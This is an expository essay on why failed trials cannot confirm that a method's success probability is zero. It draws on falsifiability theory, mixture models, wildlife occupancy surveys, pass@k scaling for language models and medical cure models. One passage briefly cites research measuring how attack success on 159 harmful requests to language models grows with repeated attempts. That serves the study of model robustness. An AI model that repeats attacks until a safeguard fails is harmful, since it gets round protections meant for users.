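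The theorem still applies if a tester reads the failed answers instead of merely counting them, even when the wrong answers to a mathematics problem show no sign of a workable approach. Any distribution of answers that never includes a correct one can be altered slightly so that a correct answer appears once in a billion trials. The altered distribution is close to the original, and every wrong answer appears almost exactly as often as before. Reading answers can therefore confirm zero only if the tester has some other reason to exclude the altered distribution, such as knowledge of how the method works. For example, if she knows that the method is deterministic, its chance of success on a given case must be either zero or one, so one correctly graded failure confirms zero.

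### A rule that converges without a signal

A tester who cannot confirm zero can still follow a rule that eventually gives the right answer. She says "zero" until a success appears and "positive" from then on. If s is zero, she is right from the start. If s is positive and the trials are independent, a success will eventually appear with probability one, and she is right after that.

However, while she is still saying "zero", she can never know whether that answer is final. If s is one in a thousand, she will still be wrongly saying "zero" after 1,000 trials about 37% of the time. She can't work out in advance how many trials would be enough, because that depends on s, which she is trying to learn.

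The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) describes the same situation with an ornithologist who examines ravens one at a time. If she says that all ravens are black until she sees one that is not, she will eventually be right about the ravens she observes, whatever their colours. But she may not know when she has reached the right answer, because, in William James's phrase, "no bell tolls". A more cautious colleague says nothing until he sees a raven of another colour. He never makes a mistake, but if every raven is black, he never answers the question.

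The encyclopedia also gives an argument for guessing "all black" while only black ravens appear, and the argument also applies to success probabilities. Someone who says "positive" during a run of failures must eventually switch to "zero", or she will be wrong forever about an unreachable case. If a success then appears, she must switch back, having abandoned a true answer for a false one. Someone who starts with "zero" changes her mind at most once. This is a good reason to adopt the rule as a policy, but it is not evidence that s is zero in any particular case.

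Genin and Kelly also prove that, under the same conditions, a rule that settles on a hypothesis exactly when it is true exists if and only if the hypothesis is a countable union of closed sets. This means that one could list closed hypotheses, possibly infinitely many, such that the original is true exactly when at least one of them is. "s is zero" is already closed. "s is positive" amounts to "s is at least 1/2, or at least 1/3, or at least 1/4", and so on, and each item on that list is closed. The tester's rule can therefore converge to the right answer whether s is zero or positive.

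### Claims about many cases

People who evaluate a method often want to know whether it can handle every case in a collection or whether some are beyond it. The logic of such claims goes back to the philosopher Karl Popper. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains, he pointed out that nobody can definitively show the existential statement "unicorns exist" to be false, because failing to see a unicorn in one place does not rule out seeing one elsewhere. A single unicorn would prove it, though. The reverse holds for the universal statement "all swans are white", which one black swan would refute but nobody can conclusively verify.

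"This case is unreachable" means that every possible trial would fail, while "this case is reachable" means that at least one would succeed. One success would therefore refute the first claim and confirm the second, but no finite number of failures can settle either. A claim about a collection of cases covers every possible trial on each case, and those trials are unlimited even when the number of cases is finite.

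Trials can prove that all 200 cases on a list are reachable, because one correctly graded success on each is enough. This agrees with a general rule, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia's article, that any finite conjunction of verifiable hypotheses is verifiable. If the method has succeeded on 199 of the cases and failed 10,000 times on the last, the tester has neither proved nor refuted the claim that all 200 are reachable. To refute it, she would have to show that the last case is unreachable, which trials cannot do.

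"Some case on the list is unreachable" is the negation of "every case on the list is reachable," so trials can refute it by succeeding at least once on every case, but they can never prove it. An ornithologist can settle whether all the ravens on a finite list are black by inspecting each one, whereas a tester can try every case on her list a thousand times and still not know whether one of them is unreachable. The claim that all 200 cases form a failure region is the easiest to refute, since a success on any one of them is enough.

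If a set of cases is infinite, such as every question that someone could write in English, trials cannot prove that every case is reachable, because that would take infinitely many successes. They also cannot prove that some case is unreachable, because that would require confirming that its chance of success is exactly zero. Each claim is the negation of the other, so trials cannot refute either of them.

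*On Falsifiable Statistical Hypotheses* uses an example about bread to show how an endless range affects what can be falsified. Observers can falsify the claim that bread will stop nourishing people some time next week by waiting until the week is over, but no amount of waiting can falsify the claim that it will stop on some future day. Similarly, trials can sometimes establish a claim about "every question in this set of 200" when they can't establish the same claim about "every question".

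A weaker result is possible even for an infinite set, if the cases can be put in a numbered list. In round n, the tester tries cases 1 through n, so every case gets more and more trials. After each round she names the earliest case that has not yet succeeded. If some case is unreachable, she will eventually settle on the first such case, because every case before it will have succeeded at least once. If none is unreachable, she will keep moving down the list forever. She can never be sure which situation she is in.

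Genin and Kelly use essentially this procedure to prove their second theorem. "Some case is unreachable" is a countable union of closed hypotheses, one for each case. "No case is unreachable" is not such a union if any combination of success probabilities is possible, so no rule can settle on that claim exactly when it is true. Someone who believes that a method can eventually handle every case in an infinite set is therefore in a worse position than someone who believes it can't, at least if they have only trials to rely on.

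### Does it matter, if all knowledge is fallible?

Someone might object that this problem is not specific to zero, because all empirical knowledge is fallible and scientists routinely accept claims that more data could overturn. If 10 million failures are not enough to accept that s is zero, it may seem that nobody should accept anything based on a sample.

A tester can limit her risk of error and still have a good chance of confirming some claims, but not the claim that s is exactly zero. After 2,995 straight failures, she can declare "s is below 0.001" with at most a 5% risk of error, and if s is zero, she will correctly make the declaration every time. A larger test can also confirm the claim when s is small but positive. If she runs 50,000 trials and declares "s is below 0.001" when no more than 37 succeed, her risk of error is about 3%, and if s is 0.0005, she will make the correct declaration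 about 99% of the time. With the same 5% limit on errors, her chance of confirming that s is exactly zero is at most 5%, however many trials she runs.

The choice of 5% is a convention. Popper thought that a statistical hypothesis could be falsified in practice only if scientists decided to treat very improbable events as ruled out, and he asked where the "high improbability" should begin. Scientists could also adopt a convention under which enough failures count as confirming zero, but it would not limit their chance of error. A stricter convention for claims like "s is below 0.001" can be met with a larger sample, but for "s is zero", no sample size keeps the chance of wrongly confirming zero below even 50% across all positive values of s unless the tester also accepts a poor chance of confirming zero when it is true.

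*On Falsifiable Statistical Hypotheses* notes that radiation in space can flip bits in a computer's memory, so even routine calculations can go wrong. Engineers can make that risk as small as they like by using redundant circuits or by repeating the calculation and taking the most common result. In *Inductive vs. Deductive Statistical Inference*, Genin and Kelly propose treating a statistical inference as a close relative of deduction if the investigator can set an arbitrarily small limit on the chance of error beforehand. Inferring that s is below 0.001 can meet this standard, but inferring from failures alone that s is zero cannot.

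Deborah Mayo and Aris Spanos have proposed a different standard, under which evidence severely tests a hypothesis if less favourable evidence would probably have appeared if the hypothesis were false. Applying it here leads to the same conclusion. If s were one in a billion, a thousand trials would almost certainly all fail anyway, so a thousand failures are not a severe test of the hypothesis that s is zero.

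Samples cannot confirm some other important claims either. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) applies Genin and Kelly's theorem to questions about what would have happened in different circumstances. Suppose half the patients given a drug in a trial recover, and so do half of those not given it. The drug may do nothing, or it may cure half the patients and prevent the other half from recovering. The trial results would be the same in both cases. Researchers can distinguish these cases only with further assumptions, and Ibeling and Icard prove that any assumption strong enough to justify such inferences in general is itself statistically unverifiable.

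Scientists do not have to abandon such hypotheses. *On Falsifiable Statistical Hypotheses* argues that many respectable hypotheses, especially causal ones, can be neither verified nor falsified with a limit on error, although methods for investigating them may still converge to the truth. An engineer may likewise have good practical reasons to assume that a case is unreachable and stop spending money on it, but she cannot honestly report "s = 0" with 95% confidence based on failed trials.

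## Failure records across many cases

Trials cannot confirm that any particular case is unreachable, but results from a large collection of cases might still show that some share of them must be, without identifying which. An analyst who knew that share could use it as the prior probability that a new case of the same kind has an s of zero. That prior is otherwise hard to justify.

The number of trials per case limits what failure records across many cases can show. Adding cases makes the results more precise, but with only a few trials on each, very different collections of cases can produce the same results.

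### What n trials per case reveal

The *distribution of success probabilities* is how s varies from case to case across a collection. The first *moment* of this distribution is the average of s, the second is the average of s², and so on. If someone picks a case at random and runs two trials on it, the second moment is the chance that both succeed.

For a single case with success probability s, two independent trials produce no success with probability 1 − 2s + s², one success with probability 2s − 2s², and two with probability s². Averaging over all the cases turns s into the first moment of the distribution of s, and s² into the second. The expected shares of cases with no success, one success and two successes therefore depend only on these two moments. With n trials per case, the corresponding formulas contain powers up to sⁿ. Ye and Bickel (2021) explain in *Binomial Mixture Model With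 U-shape Constraint* that the results therefore reveal only the first n moments, even if the number of cases is unlimited.

### Two populations with the same results

Suppose a tester runs two trials on each case in one of two large populations.

| | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Success probabilities | 0 for a third of cases, 0.6 for the rest | About 0.117 for half, about 0.683 for half |
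| First moment | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Second moment | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Cases with no success | 44% | 44% |
| Cases with one success | 32% | 32% |
| Cases with two successes | 24% | 24% |
| Unreachable cases | One third | None |

Of the cases that fail twice, about 76% are unreachable in A and none are unreachable in B. A million more cases would not help the tester tell A from B, because samples from both follow exactly the same probabilities. A tester who keeps running trials on one case can follow a rule that eventually gives the right answer, but no rule can do that here, because the tester adds more cases without running more trials on each.

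A third trial separates the two populations. The method succeeds in exactly one of three trials on 19.2% of the cases in A and 24.0% of those in B, a difference that testing 1,000 cases would usually reveal. A tester who knew the three-trial percentages exactly could rule out every population except A. The percentages determine the first three moments of s, which in turn determine the average of s(s − 0.6)². That average is zero for A. Because the expression is never negative, any population with the same moments can contain only cases where s is 0 or 0.6.

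A has unusually few different values of s. In a more varied population, s might be 0 for a third of cases, 0.4 for a third and 0.8 for a third. Another population, where s is about 0.073 for half the cases and about 0.727 for the other half, has no unreachable cases but gives the same three-trial results: no successes in 40.8% of cases, one in 17.6%, two in 22.4% and three in 19.2%. A fourth trial would distinguish these two populations, but other populations with no unreachable cases would still match the first.

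Ye and Bickel give the general rule that, if s is known to take only K values, the results determine its distribution if and only if n is at least 2K − 1. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applies this rule to language models that judge the same item repeatedly, and finds that separating two groups of items takes at least three judgements of each item. With real problems or documents, there is seldom reason to think that s takes only two or three values. If s varies continuously, some population with no unreachable cases matches the results exactly, whatever n is.

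Someone with a fixed number of trials may therefore learn more by spreading them over fewer cases. Gormley and Frühwirth-Schnatter (2018), in *Mixtures of Experts Models*, simulated 500 trials in two ways, using two groups of cases with success probabilities of about 0.27 and 0.82. With five trials on each of 100 cases, their estimates clustered around the true values. With two trials on each of 250 cases, the estimates spread along a curve of values that fit the data about equally well. Two trials per case provide only two equations for three unknowns: the success probability in each group and the share of cases in the first.

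### Limits on the unreachable share

A method never succeeds on an unreachable case, so the share of cases with no success is an upper limit on the unreachable share. If 440 of 1,000 cases have no success, at most 440 are unreachable, provided the grader has not accepted any wrong answers. If the 1,000 cases are a random sample from a larger collection, the upper limit for the whole collection is about 46.6% at 95% confidence.

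*Estimation of a Two-component Mixture Model with Applications to Multiple Testing* (Patra and Sen, 2012) studies a general version of this problem, in which data come from a mixture of two groups and the analyst knows how only one behaves. Here the known group is the unreachable cases, which always produce zero successes. Patra and Sen show that, without assumptions about the other group, the data determine only the smallest share that group could make up, which here is the share of cases with at least one success. The unreachable share can therefore be no larger than the share of cases with no successes, but it could be as small as zero.

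If the trials are independent, the analyst can lower the upper limit. With two trials per case, it is

1 − (first moment)² / (second moment).

For A and B, the largest possible share of unreachable cases is 1 − 0.16/0.24, or one third, compared with 44% from counting failures. If more than a third were unreachable, the rest would need higher success probabilities to keep the average at 0.4, and that would push the second moment above 0.24. Every share from zero to one third fits the data, because mixing A and B in any proportion gives the same results.

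More trials per case usually reduce the upper limit on the unreachable share, but the lower limit stays at zero unless the trials determine the distribution completely. For example, in the population with values of 0, 0.4 and 0.8, exact results from three trials per case would be consistent with any unreachable share from zero to about 36%.

The lower limit on the share of cases that are practically unreachable can be well above zero. Suppose a tester runs 32 trials on each of 1,000 cases, and 440 cases never succeed. A case with s above 0.1 has at most a 3.4% chance of failing all 32 trials, so few of the 440 can be such cases. With 95% confidence, at least 39% of cases in the wider collection have an s of 0.1 or less. The same data give no lower limit for a threshold of 0.01, because cases just above it would fail all 32 trials about 72% of the time.

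The lower limit on the share of cases with an s of exactly zero also rises above zero if every case either always or never succeeds. Two trials on the same case then always agree. Conversely, if the probability of disagreement is exactly zero, every s must be 0 or 1, and the share of cases with no success is exactly the unreachable share.

But no sample can confirm that disagreements have zero probability. If two trials agree on all 1,000 cases, the rule of three shows only that they disagree on at most about 0.3% of cases in the collection. If the failing cases had a success probability s of one in a million, two trials would disagree on only about two in a million of them. The trials would almost certainly still agree on all 1,000 cases, although none of the failing cases would be unreachable. Trials can also agree perfectly because a server returns stored answers. Only knowledge of how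 the method works could show whether the failing cases are unreachable.

Population A has the same weakness. Three trials per case rule out every other population only if the tester knows the percentages exactly. Estimates from a sample always have some margin of error, so the chances of success that appear to be zero could be slightly higher.

### Estimating the whole distribution

Statisticians can still learn a good deal about how s varies. *Learning Populations of Parameters* (Tian, Kong and Valiant, 2017) presents a method for data with many cases and few trials on each. It first estimates each moment of the distribution of s, up to the nth. To estimate the second moment, for example, it calculates the share of pairs of trials in which both succeeded for each case, then averages these shares over the cases. The method then finds a distribution over a fine grid of values between 0 and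 1 whose moments are as close as possible to the estimates.

Tian and colleagues measure error by *earth mover's distance*, the average amount s would have to change across all cases to turn the estimated distribution into the true one. They prove that, with high probability, the error is at most π/n plus a term for sampling error that shrinks as the number of cases grows. They also prove that no method can guarantee an average error below 1/(4n), however many cases there are. The second proof uses pairs of distributions that have the same first n moments but are more than 1/(2n) apart. A and B share their first two moments and are about 0.16 apart, which is closer than the pairs in the proof. Any estimate based on two trials per case must therefore be at least 0.08 from one of them.

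The simpler approach is to treat each case's observed success rate as its s. With two trials per case from population A, this would put 44% of cases at zero, 32% at one half and 24% at one. The approach's error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, even with unlimited cases.

The new method's stated guarantee is weak at small n. With ten trials per case, π/n is 0.31, and the sampling term falls below 0.1 only with roughly 600 trillion cases. The method did much better on real data. Tian and colleagues estimated how often each of 25,156 scheduled flights left at least 15 minutes late, using six or ten records per flight. They had at least 50 records for each flight, and the estimated distribution was very close to the one from the full records.

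A few moments can sometimes be enough. Tian and colleagues also studied about 8,000 litters of puppies to see whether the chance that a puppy is male varied between litters. The first moment of that chance was about 0.497 and the second about 0.249. If the average is one half, the second moment is at least 0.25, with equality only when every litter has the same chance. The data were therefore consistent with only a little variation. They would also fit chances slightly different from one half, such as 0.501. For most purposes a difference that small is unimportant, but it matters a great deal when the question is whether s is zero.

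Earth mover's distance is barely affected by this difference. Changing s from 0 to 0.001 for a third of all cases moves the distribution by only about 0.0003. An estimate could be excellent by this measure but completely wrong about the unreachable share.

Vinayak, Kong and colleagues analysed the standard alternative in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters* (2019). This method chooses the distribution that makes the observed results most probable. With N cases and n trials per case, its error is on the order of 1/n until n reaches roughly the logarithm of N, and on the order of 1/√(n log N) over a wide range beyond that. Both rates are the best possible up to a constant factor. Tian's method breaks down in the second range because it relies on high moments, which are hard to estimate accurately.

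Vinayak and colleagues also point out that many distributions can fit the data equally well. If the two-trial results are 44%, 32% and 24%, A and B are both best fits. A program that reports A has found only one possible answer, so the third of cases that A places at zero is not evidence that unreachable cases exist.

### Models that assume a share at zero

Analysts often assume a form for the distribution of s, which can produce a definite estimate of the unreachable share even when the data do not determine it. A *zero-inflated* model assumes that some share of cases has an s of exactly zero and estimates that share along with the success probabilities of the other cases. In the simplest version, the other cases all have the same s. A *beta-binomial* model assumes that s follows a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 that puts no cases at exactly zero. A *two-group* model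 assumes that s takes two values.

All three models can fit results of 44%, 32% and 24% exactly. The simplest zero-inflated model gives population A, in which a third of cases are unreachable. The beta-binomial model fits with a Beta(0.8, 1.2) distribution, which has no unreachable cases. The two-group model can give A, B or many other answers.

Ecologists face the same problem when they survey wildlife. A site is a case, a visit is a trial, and seeing the species is a success. If nobody sees the species on any visit, it may be absent or the observers may have missed it. Royle (2006), in *Site Occupancy Models with Heterogeneous Detection Probabilities*, fitted several zero-inflated models to records of birds at 50 sites, each visited 11 times in about a month. Observers never saw a tree swallow at 21 of the sites. The models made different assumptions about how the chance of seeing a swallow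 varied among sites where the species was present.

| Assumed chance of detection where swallows are present | Estimated share of sites without swallows | Misfit (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Same at every site | 41% | 43.7 |
| One of two values | 34% | 8.8 |
| Logit-normal (a transformed bell curve) | 22% | 9.7 |
| Beta distribution | 8% | 9.8 |

The last three models fit about equally well, but one estimate is four times another. The usual standard errors don't reflect this difference, because each is calculated on the assumption that its own model is correct. The standard error for the two-value model was only seven percentage points.

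Royle explains that this can happen when the first n moments of one distribution are all the same fraction of those of another. The first distribution with no absences then gives the same results as the second with some absences added. The reachable cases in A have moments of 0.6 and 0.36. B's moments, 0.4 and 0.24, are two thirds of these, so A matches B when a third of A's cases are at zero. Royle credits the insight to Link (2003), who found a similar problem in estimating how many animals a survey has missed altogether.

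Common models can come very close to matching each other, though they usually do not match exactly. In one of Royle's calculations, the species was absent from 25% of sites, detection chances followed a logit-normal distribution, and observers visited each site five times. The closest beta model implied that the species was absent from 9% of sites, and the closest two-value model implied 38%. With 200 sites, a test would reject either wrong model about 5% of the time, no more often than it would reject the correct one. Reliably distinguishing the beta model from the correct one would take roughly 300,000 sites. Increasing the visits to 10 or 20 generally helped only a little.

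Assuming the same detection chance at every site gave the largest error, implying that the species was absent from 49% of sites. When detection chances vary, sites with low chances produce more blank records than the average chance would predict. A model that assumes equal chances can only account for the extra blanks as absences. Similarly, an analyst who assumes that a method is equally likely to succeed on every case it can solve will tend to overestimate how many cases it can't solve.

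### Checking whether the answer depends on the model

An analyst can start by fitting several models, including at least one with no unreachable cases, and comparing their fit and estimates. Royle's blue jay data mostly passed this check. Detection chances seemed to vary little between sites, and all but the worst-fitting model estimated that the species was absent from 25% to 28% of them. In *N$_c$-mixture occupancy model* (2023), eight surveys found no fishers (a relative of the weasel) at 400 of 464 sites. Three zero-inflated models gave similar estimates of how many sites had fishers but different estimates of how many animals there were. Models without extra zeros fitted significantly worse.

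Agreement between a few models gives only limited reassurance, because they may share a wrong assumption. A stricter check is to search over all distributions that fit the moments within sampling error, and report the largest and smallest unreachable shares. The smallest will normally be zero, so any positive lower limit must come from an additional assumption, which the analyst should state and defend.

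Simulations can test a model against a known truth. *Bayesian Non-Parametric Detection Heterogeneity in Ecological Models* (2020) simulated six visits to each site, with a species present at 70% of sites and two possible detection probabilities. The correct model, with two groups, gave reliable estimates throughout. A more flexible model also gave central estimates near 70%, but it was less certain about the upper limit, especially when one group was hard to detect. The upper limit on presence sets the lower limit on absence, so the uncertainty appeared where the theory says the data are least informative.

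These errors come mostly from low detection chances. When Royle repeated his calculation with higher and less variable chances, the same two wrong models implied absence from about 25% and 26% of sites, very close to the truth. A tester may be able to raise the chances of success by giving the method a larger budget, or make them less variable by grouping cases of similar difficulty. But a larger budget makes it a different method, so the result would apply only to the version with that budget. Models that give the same predictions for the trials already run may also give different predictions for many more attempts.

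It may not matter which model is right if they all lead to the same decision. In *Audits as Evidence*, Kline and Walters (2019) analysed experiments that sent fictitious applications to real job advertisements. They used the moments of employers' response rates to put limits on the share of jobs that illegally discriminate, without assuming one exact distribution. In *Reasonable Doubt* (2020), they estimated that 17% of employers discriminate by race. They then compared two rules for choosing which employers to investigate, one based on a model with two types of employer and the other allowing for every distribution the data could not exclude. The second rule led to only slightly fewer investigations. A tester deciding which failed cases to abandon could make the same comparison between a model with unreachable cases and one in which those cases have a very small s.

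## Success curves that level off

A finite stretch of a success curve cannot show that the curve has stopped rising for good, so it cannot show that a method will never solve the remaining cases. People often judge a method's limits by how its results improve with more attempts, and they may conclude that the remaining cases are out of reach when the share solved rises quickly and then hardly moves. Epoch AI, a research organisation, drew a curve of this kind for FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems.

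### The curve and its limit

The usual measure is *pass@k*, the share of cases solved at least once in k attempts. On one case, k independent attempts include at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ. Averaging over the cases gives

pass@k = average of 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ.

As k grows, (1 − s)ᵏ shrinks towards zero if s is positive and stays at 1 if s is zero. The curve therefore climbs towards 100% minus the share of cases where s is zero. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves this for any distribution of s. The curve levels off below 100% if and only if some cases are unreachable.

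The formula has to be applied to each case before the results are averaged. Suppose s is 0.3 for half the cases and zero for the other half. Putting the average of 0.15 into the formula predicts that ten attempts will solve 80% of cases, but the true figure is 49%. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) warns of the same overestimate when s varies between problems.

Testers normally run n trials on each case and use the results to estimate the curve for every k up to n. For each case, they calculate the chance that k of its n trials, picked at random, include a success. The last step of the estimated curve, from n − 1 attempts to n, therefore depends only on cases with exactly one success. If there are none, the curve is flat at its end, whatever the chances of success on the unsolved cases. The whole curve up to n attempts gives only the first n moments of s, and these usually fit some population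 with no unreachable cases.

Researchers sometimes treat the end of a measured curve as its limit. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) compares language models before and after a type of training by their pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, and describes a drop in this score as a shrinking of the "reachable set". But if training lowered the chance of solving a problem on each attempt from 1 in 50 to 1 in 5,000, the chance of solving it in 256 attempts would fall from 99% to 5%, and the problem would still be reachable.

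Sometimes the curve that levels off measures voting accuracy rather than pass@k. A system that has to return one answer, with no grader to help it choose, may return the most common answer among its attempts. Suppose the correct answer appears in 30% of attempts and one particular wrong answer in 40%. Ten attempts will include the correct answer 97% of the time, but with more attempts the vote becomes more likely to pick the wrong one. Bay and Yearick show that voting accuracy levels off at the share of problems whose most common answer is correct. A plateau in voting accuracy is therefore not evidence that the method can never succeed on the remaining cases.

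### Why the unsolved share can fall so slowly

For any reachable case, the chance of remaining unsolved falls exponentially with the number of attempts. If s is 0.1, that chance is 35% after ten attempts and 0.003% after a hundred. Across a collection of cases, though, researchers have often found that the unsolved share falls much more slowly, following a *power law*, in which each doubling of k reduces the share by the same proportion.

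*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explained how both can be true. The study examined records of the Pythia language models attempting 128 competition mathematics problems, and of attempts to make other models answer 159 harmful requests. Success on each problem or request followed the exponential rule, while the averages mostly followed power laws. The difference came from a small share of cases with an extremely low chance of success per attempt (s).

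A rough calculation shows why. After k attempts, the method has probably solved most cases with s well above 1/k and few with s well below it, so the unsolved share is close to the share of cases with s below 1/k. If the share of cases with s below x is proportional to xᵇ for small x, the unsolved share falls in proportion to k⁻ᵇ. A small b means many cases have s very near zero. Schaeffer and colleagues prove a precise version of this power law. Under mild conditions, they also prove the converse, that a power-law curve with exponent b requires a distribution of s with this shape near zero. They measure the negative logarithm of pass@k, which nearly equals the unsolved share once most cases are solved.

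The attack success rate for one model in the data, Llama 3 8B, improved faster than any power law. Attackers succeeded on every request within the number of attempts allowed, so there was no group of very hard requests to slow the improvement.

In *More Bang for the Buck*, Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) derive the power law for the unsolved share directly and say that exponents below 1 are more common for language models. With such an exponent, the average number of attempts needed to solve a randomly chosen problem is infinite, because the hardest problems take so many. Someone who works on each problem until it is solved will eventually get stuck on one of them. Meir and colleagues prove that it is better to try each problem once, discard those that are solved and repeat with the rest. A tester can therefore have good reason to move on from an unsolved problem without believing that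 the method will never solve it.

### A slow rise that looks like a plateau

Suppose the share of cases still unsolved after k attempts is roughly 0.25 × k^(−0.03). It is 22.5% after 32 attempts, 20.3% after 1,000 and 16.5% after a million, but it tends to zero as k grows. The table compares this curve with one that levels off at about 15%, given by roughly 0.15 + 0.107 × k^(−0.1).

| Attempts per case (k) | Unsolved if no case is unreachable | Unsolved if 15% are unreachable |
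|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0% | 25.7% |
| 32 | 22.5% | 22.6% |
| 100 | 21.8% | 21.8% |
| 1,000 | 20.3% | 20.4% |
| 10,000 | 19.0% | 19.3% |
| 1 million | 16.5% | 17.7% |
| 1 billion | 13.4% | 16.3% |
| Limit | 0% | 15% |

With a sample of 1,000 cases, the margin of error at 10,000 attempts is about 2.4 percentage points either way, eight times the gap between the curves. Neither curve is close to its limit by then. Cutting the first curve's unsolved share from 25% to 12.5% would take about 11 billion attempts.

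The choice of axis can also make it harder to tell whether a curve has leveled off. The first curve gains about 3.2 points between 1 and 100 attempts, and about 1.5 over the next 900. On a graph with evenly spaced attempts, it seems to rise sharply and then stop. If each step along the axis instead multiplies the number of attempts by ten, the curve gains around 1.5 points per step and shows little sign of stopping.

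Flat stretches last longer when the collection is small. If 128 problems followed the first curve, a tester who had made 1,000 attempts on each would have to continue to about 3,700 attempts on each before expecting to solve one more. A fixed list of problems can't follow a power law forever. Once k is well above 1/s for the hardest reachable problem, the remaining gap closes exponentially, but the tester doesn't know how large that k is.

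The first curve requires s to be below one in a million for about 17% of the cases and below one in a billion for about 14%. A tester may find values this small implausible for a particular method, but would have to argue that from knowledge of the method, because 10,000 attempts per case would not show whether such values exist.

Grading errors can create a false plateau or hide a real one. If the grader rejects every correct answer to some problems, the curve levels off below 100% even though the method can solve them. If it occasionally accepts wrong answers at random, the curve eventually reaches 100% even if the method can't solve some problems.

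### Predicting many attempts from few

Several groups have tried to predict pass@k at large k without running all the attempts. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, tested three approaches on records of 10,000 attempts per problem. They gave each approach a small part of the records and compared its predictions with the full results.

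The most common approach, drawing a straight line through the early part of the curve on logarithmic axes, did badly and often predicted that more than 100% of problems would be solved. The method of Schaeffer and colleagues, which sorts the observed success rates into bins and then fits a distribution of s, did better but consistently predicted too few solutions at large k. Kazdan and colleagues instead fitted a beta-binomial model directly to the counts of successes. They also directed more attempts to the problems with the fewest successes, because pass@1,000 on an easy problem is almost the same whether s is 0.25 or 0.75. Their predictions were the closest to the full results across the models and datasets they tested.

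In a simulation with 64 problems and only 256 attempts in total, Kazdan and colleagues' estimates of pass@1,000 were typically off by about 0.2 percentage points, compared with 17 points for the older binned method. However, they drew the success probabilities from a uniform distribution, which is a special case of the beta distribution their model assumes. Real collections of problems may not follow a beta distribution, and they acknowledge that their prediction may not equal the true pass@k even with unlimited attempts.

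Accurate predictions of this kind don't show whether any case is unreachable. The main model assumes that every s is strictly between 0 and 1, so it implies that pass@k approaches 100% as k grows. In another simulation, half the problems had an s of 0.3 and half had an s of zero. When attempts were spread evenly, the model could not separate impossible problems from hard ones, and it predicted too many solutions. Concentrating attempts on the unsolved problems brought the prediction for 1,000 attempts close to the true 50%. The fitted distribution can produce this prediction by putting almost half its weight on extremely small values of s, but its limit is still 100%.

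Kazdan and colleagues also tried a version that puts some probability at exactly zero. The two versions could agree up to 10,000 attempts and differ afterwards, and the records cannot be used to test accuracy for values of s below about one in 10,000.

Early data can also mislead because the unsolved share may be the sum of two power laws, a large term that falls quickly and a small one that falls slowly. With few attempts, the fit follows the large term, although the small one determines what happens later. A share of cases that the method can never solve behaves like a term with an exponent of exactly zero. An exponent of 0.01 would look almost the same, but the unsolved share would eventually fall toward zero.

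The level at which a fitted curve flattens can also depend on the formula used. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) studied how success on 128 school mathematics problems improved as Pythia models received more training. Their formulas include a constant that limits success regardless of the amount of training. For a single attempt, a formula based on total computation put this ceiling at about 14%, while one based on model size and amount of training text put it at about 2%. The ceiling disappeared from the first formula at about 100 attempts per problem and from the second at about 300. They also used smaller models' results to predict those of the largest model. The error in the negative logarithm of pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, settled at about 10% for 1 and 100 attempts but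 was larger for 10,000.

### Patients who never relapse

Doctors face a similar problem when a treatment cures some patients and only delays relapse in others. A patient who has been well for five years may be cured or may relapse in the sixth. *Cure models* estimate the share of patients who will never relapse. Researchers also use them to study borrowers who never default and released prisoners who are never arrested again.

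If w is the share of patients who are cured, and R(t) is the share of the other patients who have not relapsed by time t, then

share of all patients without a relapse at time t = w + (1 − w) × R(t).

The unsolved share on a success curve has the same form. Cases the method can never solve correspond to cured patients, the number of attempts corresponds to time, and a first success corresponds to a relapse.

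Statisticians usually draw the curve with the Kaplan–Meier method, which allows for patients who leave a study early. Suppose one of ten patients relapses in month 6, so 90% remain well. Three others then leave the study. If one of the remaining six relapses in month 12, the estimate falls to 90% × 5/6, or 75%. If nobody relapses after that, the curve stays at 75%, and this plateau is the estimated cured share.

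Maller and Zhou showed in 1992 that the estimate can be trusted only if the longest possible period of observation is at least as long as the longest possible time to relapse among patients who are not cured. They called this *sufficient follow-up*. Without it, patients who relapse after the study ends count as cured, so the plateau is too high no matter how many patients take part.

A success curve from a randomised method cannot meet this condition. For any case with s between 0 and 1, the wait for the first success has no maximum, so no finite number of attempts is enough.

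### Testing whether follow-up was long enough

A long plateau with many patients still under observation suggests that follow-up was sufficient, but people can disagree about how long the plateau needs to be. Maller and Zhou therefore proposed a formal test based on the gap between the last relapse and the end of the longest follow-up. It counts the relapses in a window of the same length just before the gap. If there were many, the absence of relapses in the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

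Suppose a study followed 200 patients for ten years and the last relapse came in year 8. If six patients relapsed between years 6 and 8, the test uses a rate of 6/200, and its p-value is (1 − 0.03)²⁰⁰, or about 0.2%. The tester would conclude that follow-up was sufficient. Now suppose the study continues to year 12 and one more patient relapses a month before the end. The gap after the last relapse and the window before it are then only a month each. The window contains one relapse, so the p-value rises to 37%, and the tester would no longer conclude that follow-up was sufficient.

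The early tests did not control their errors reliably. According to *Testing for sufficient follow-up in survival data with a cure fraction* (Yuen and Musta, 2024), Maller and Zhou noticed in 1994 that their test could wrongly declare follow-up sufficient more often than its stated error rate. Their 1996 version set its threshold by simulation, assuming particular distributions for relapse and follow-up times. *Testing for sufficient follow-up in censored survival data by using extremes* (Xie, Escobar-Bach and Van Keilegom, 2023) found that this version also made the error too often, especially with longer follow-up. Other critics blamed the instability of the Kaplan–Meier curve near its end, where few patients remain. *Exact and Asymptotic Tests for Sufficient Followup in Censored Survival Data* (Maller, Resnick and Shemehsavar, 2023) derived the exact distribution of the count that the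 1996 test uses, but still described such tests as "in a very undeveloped state".

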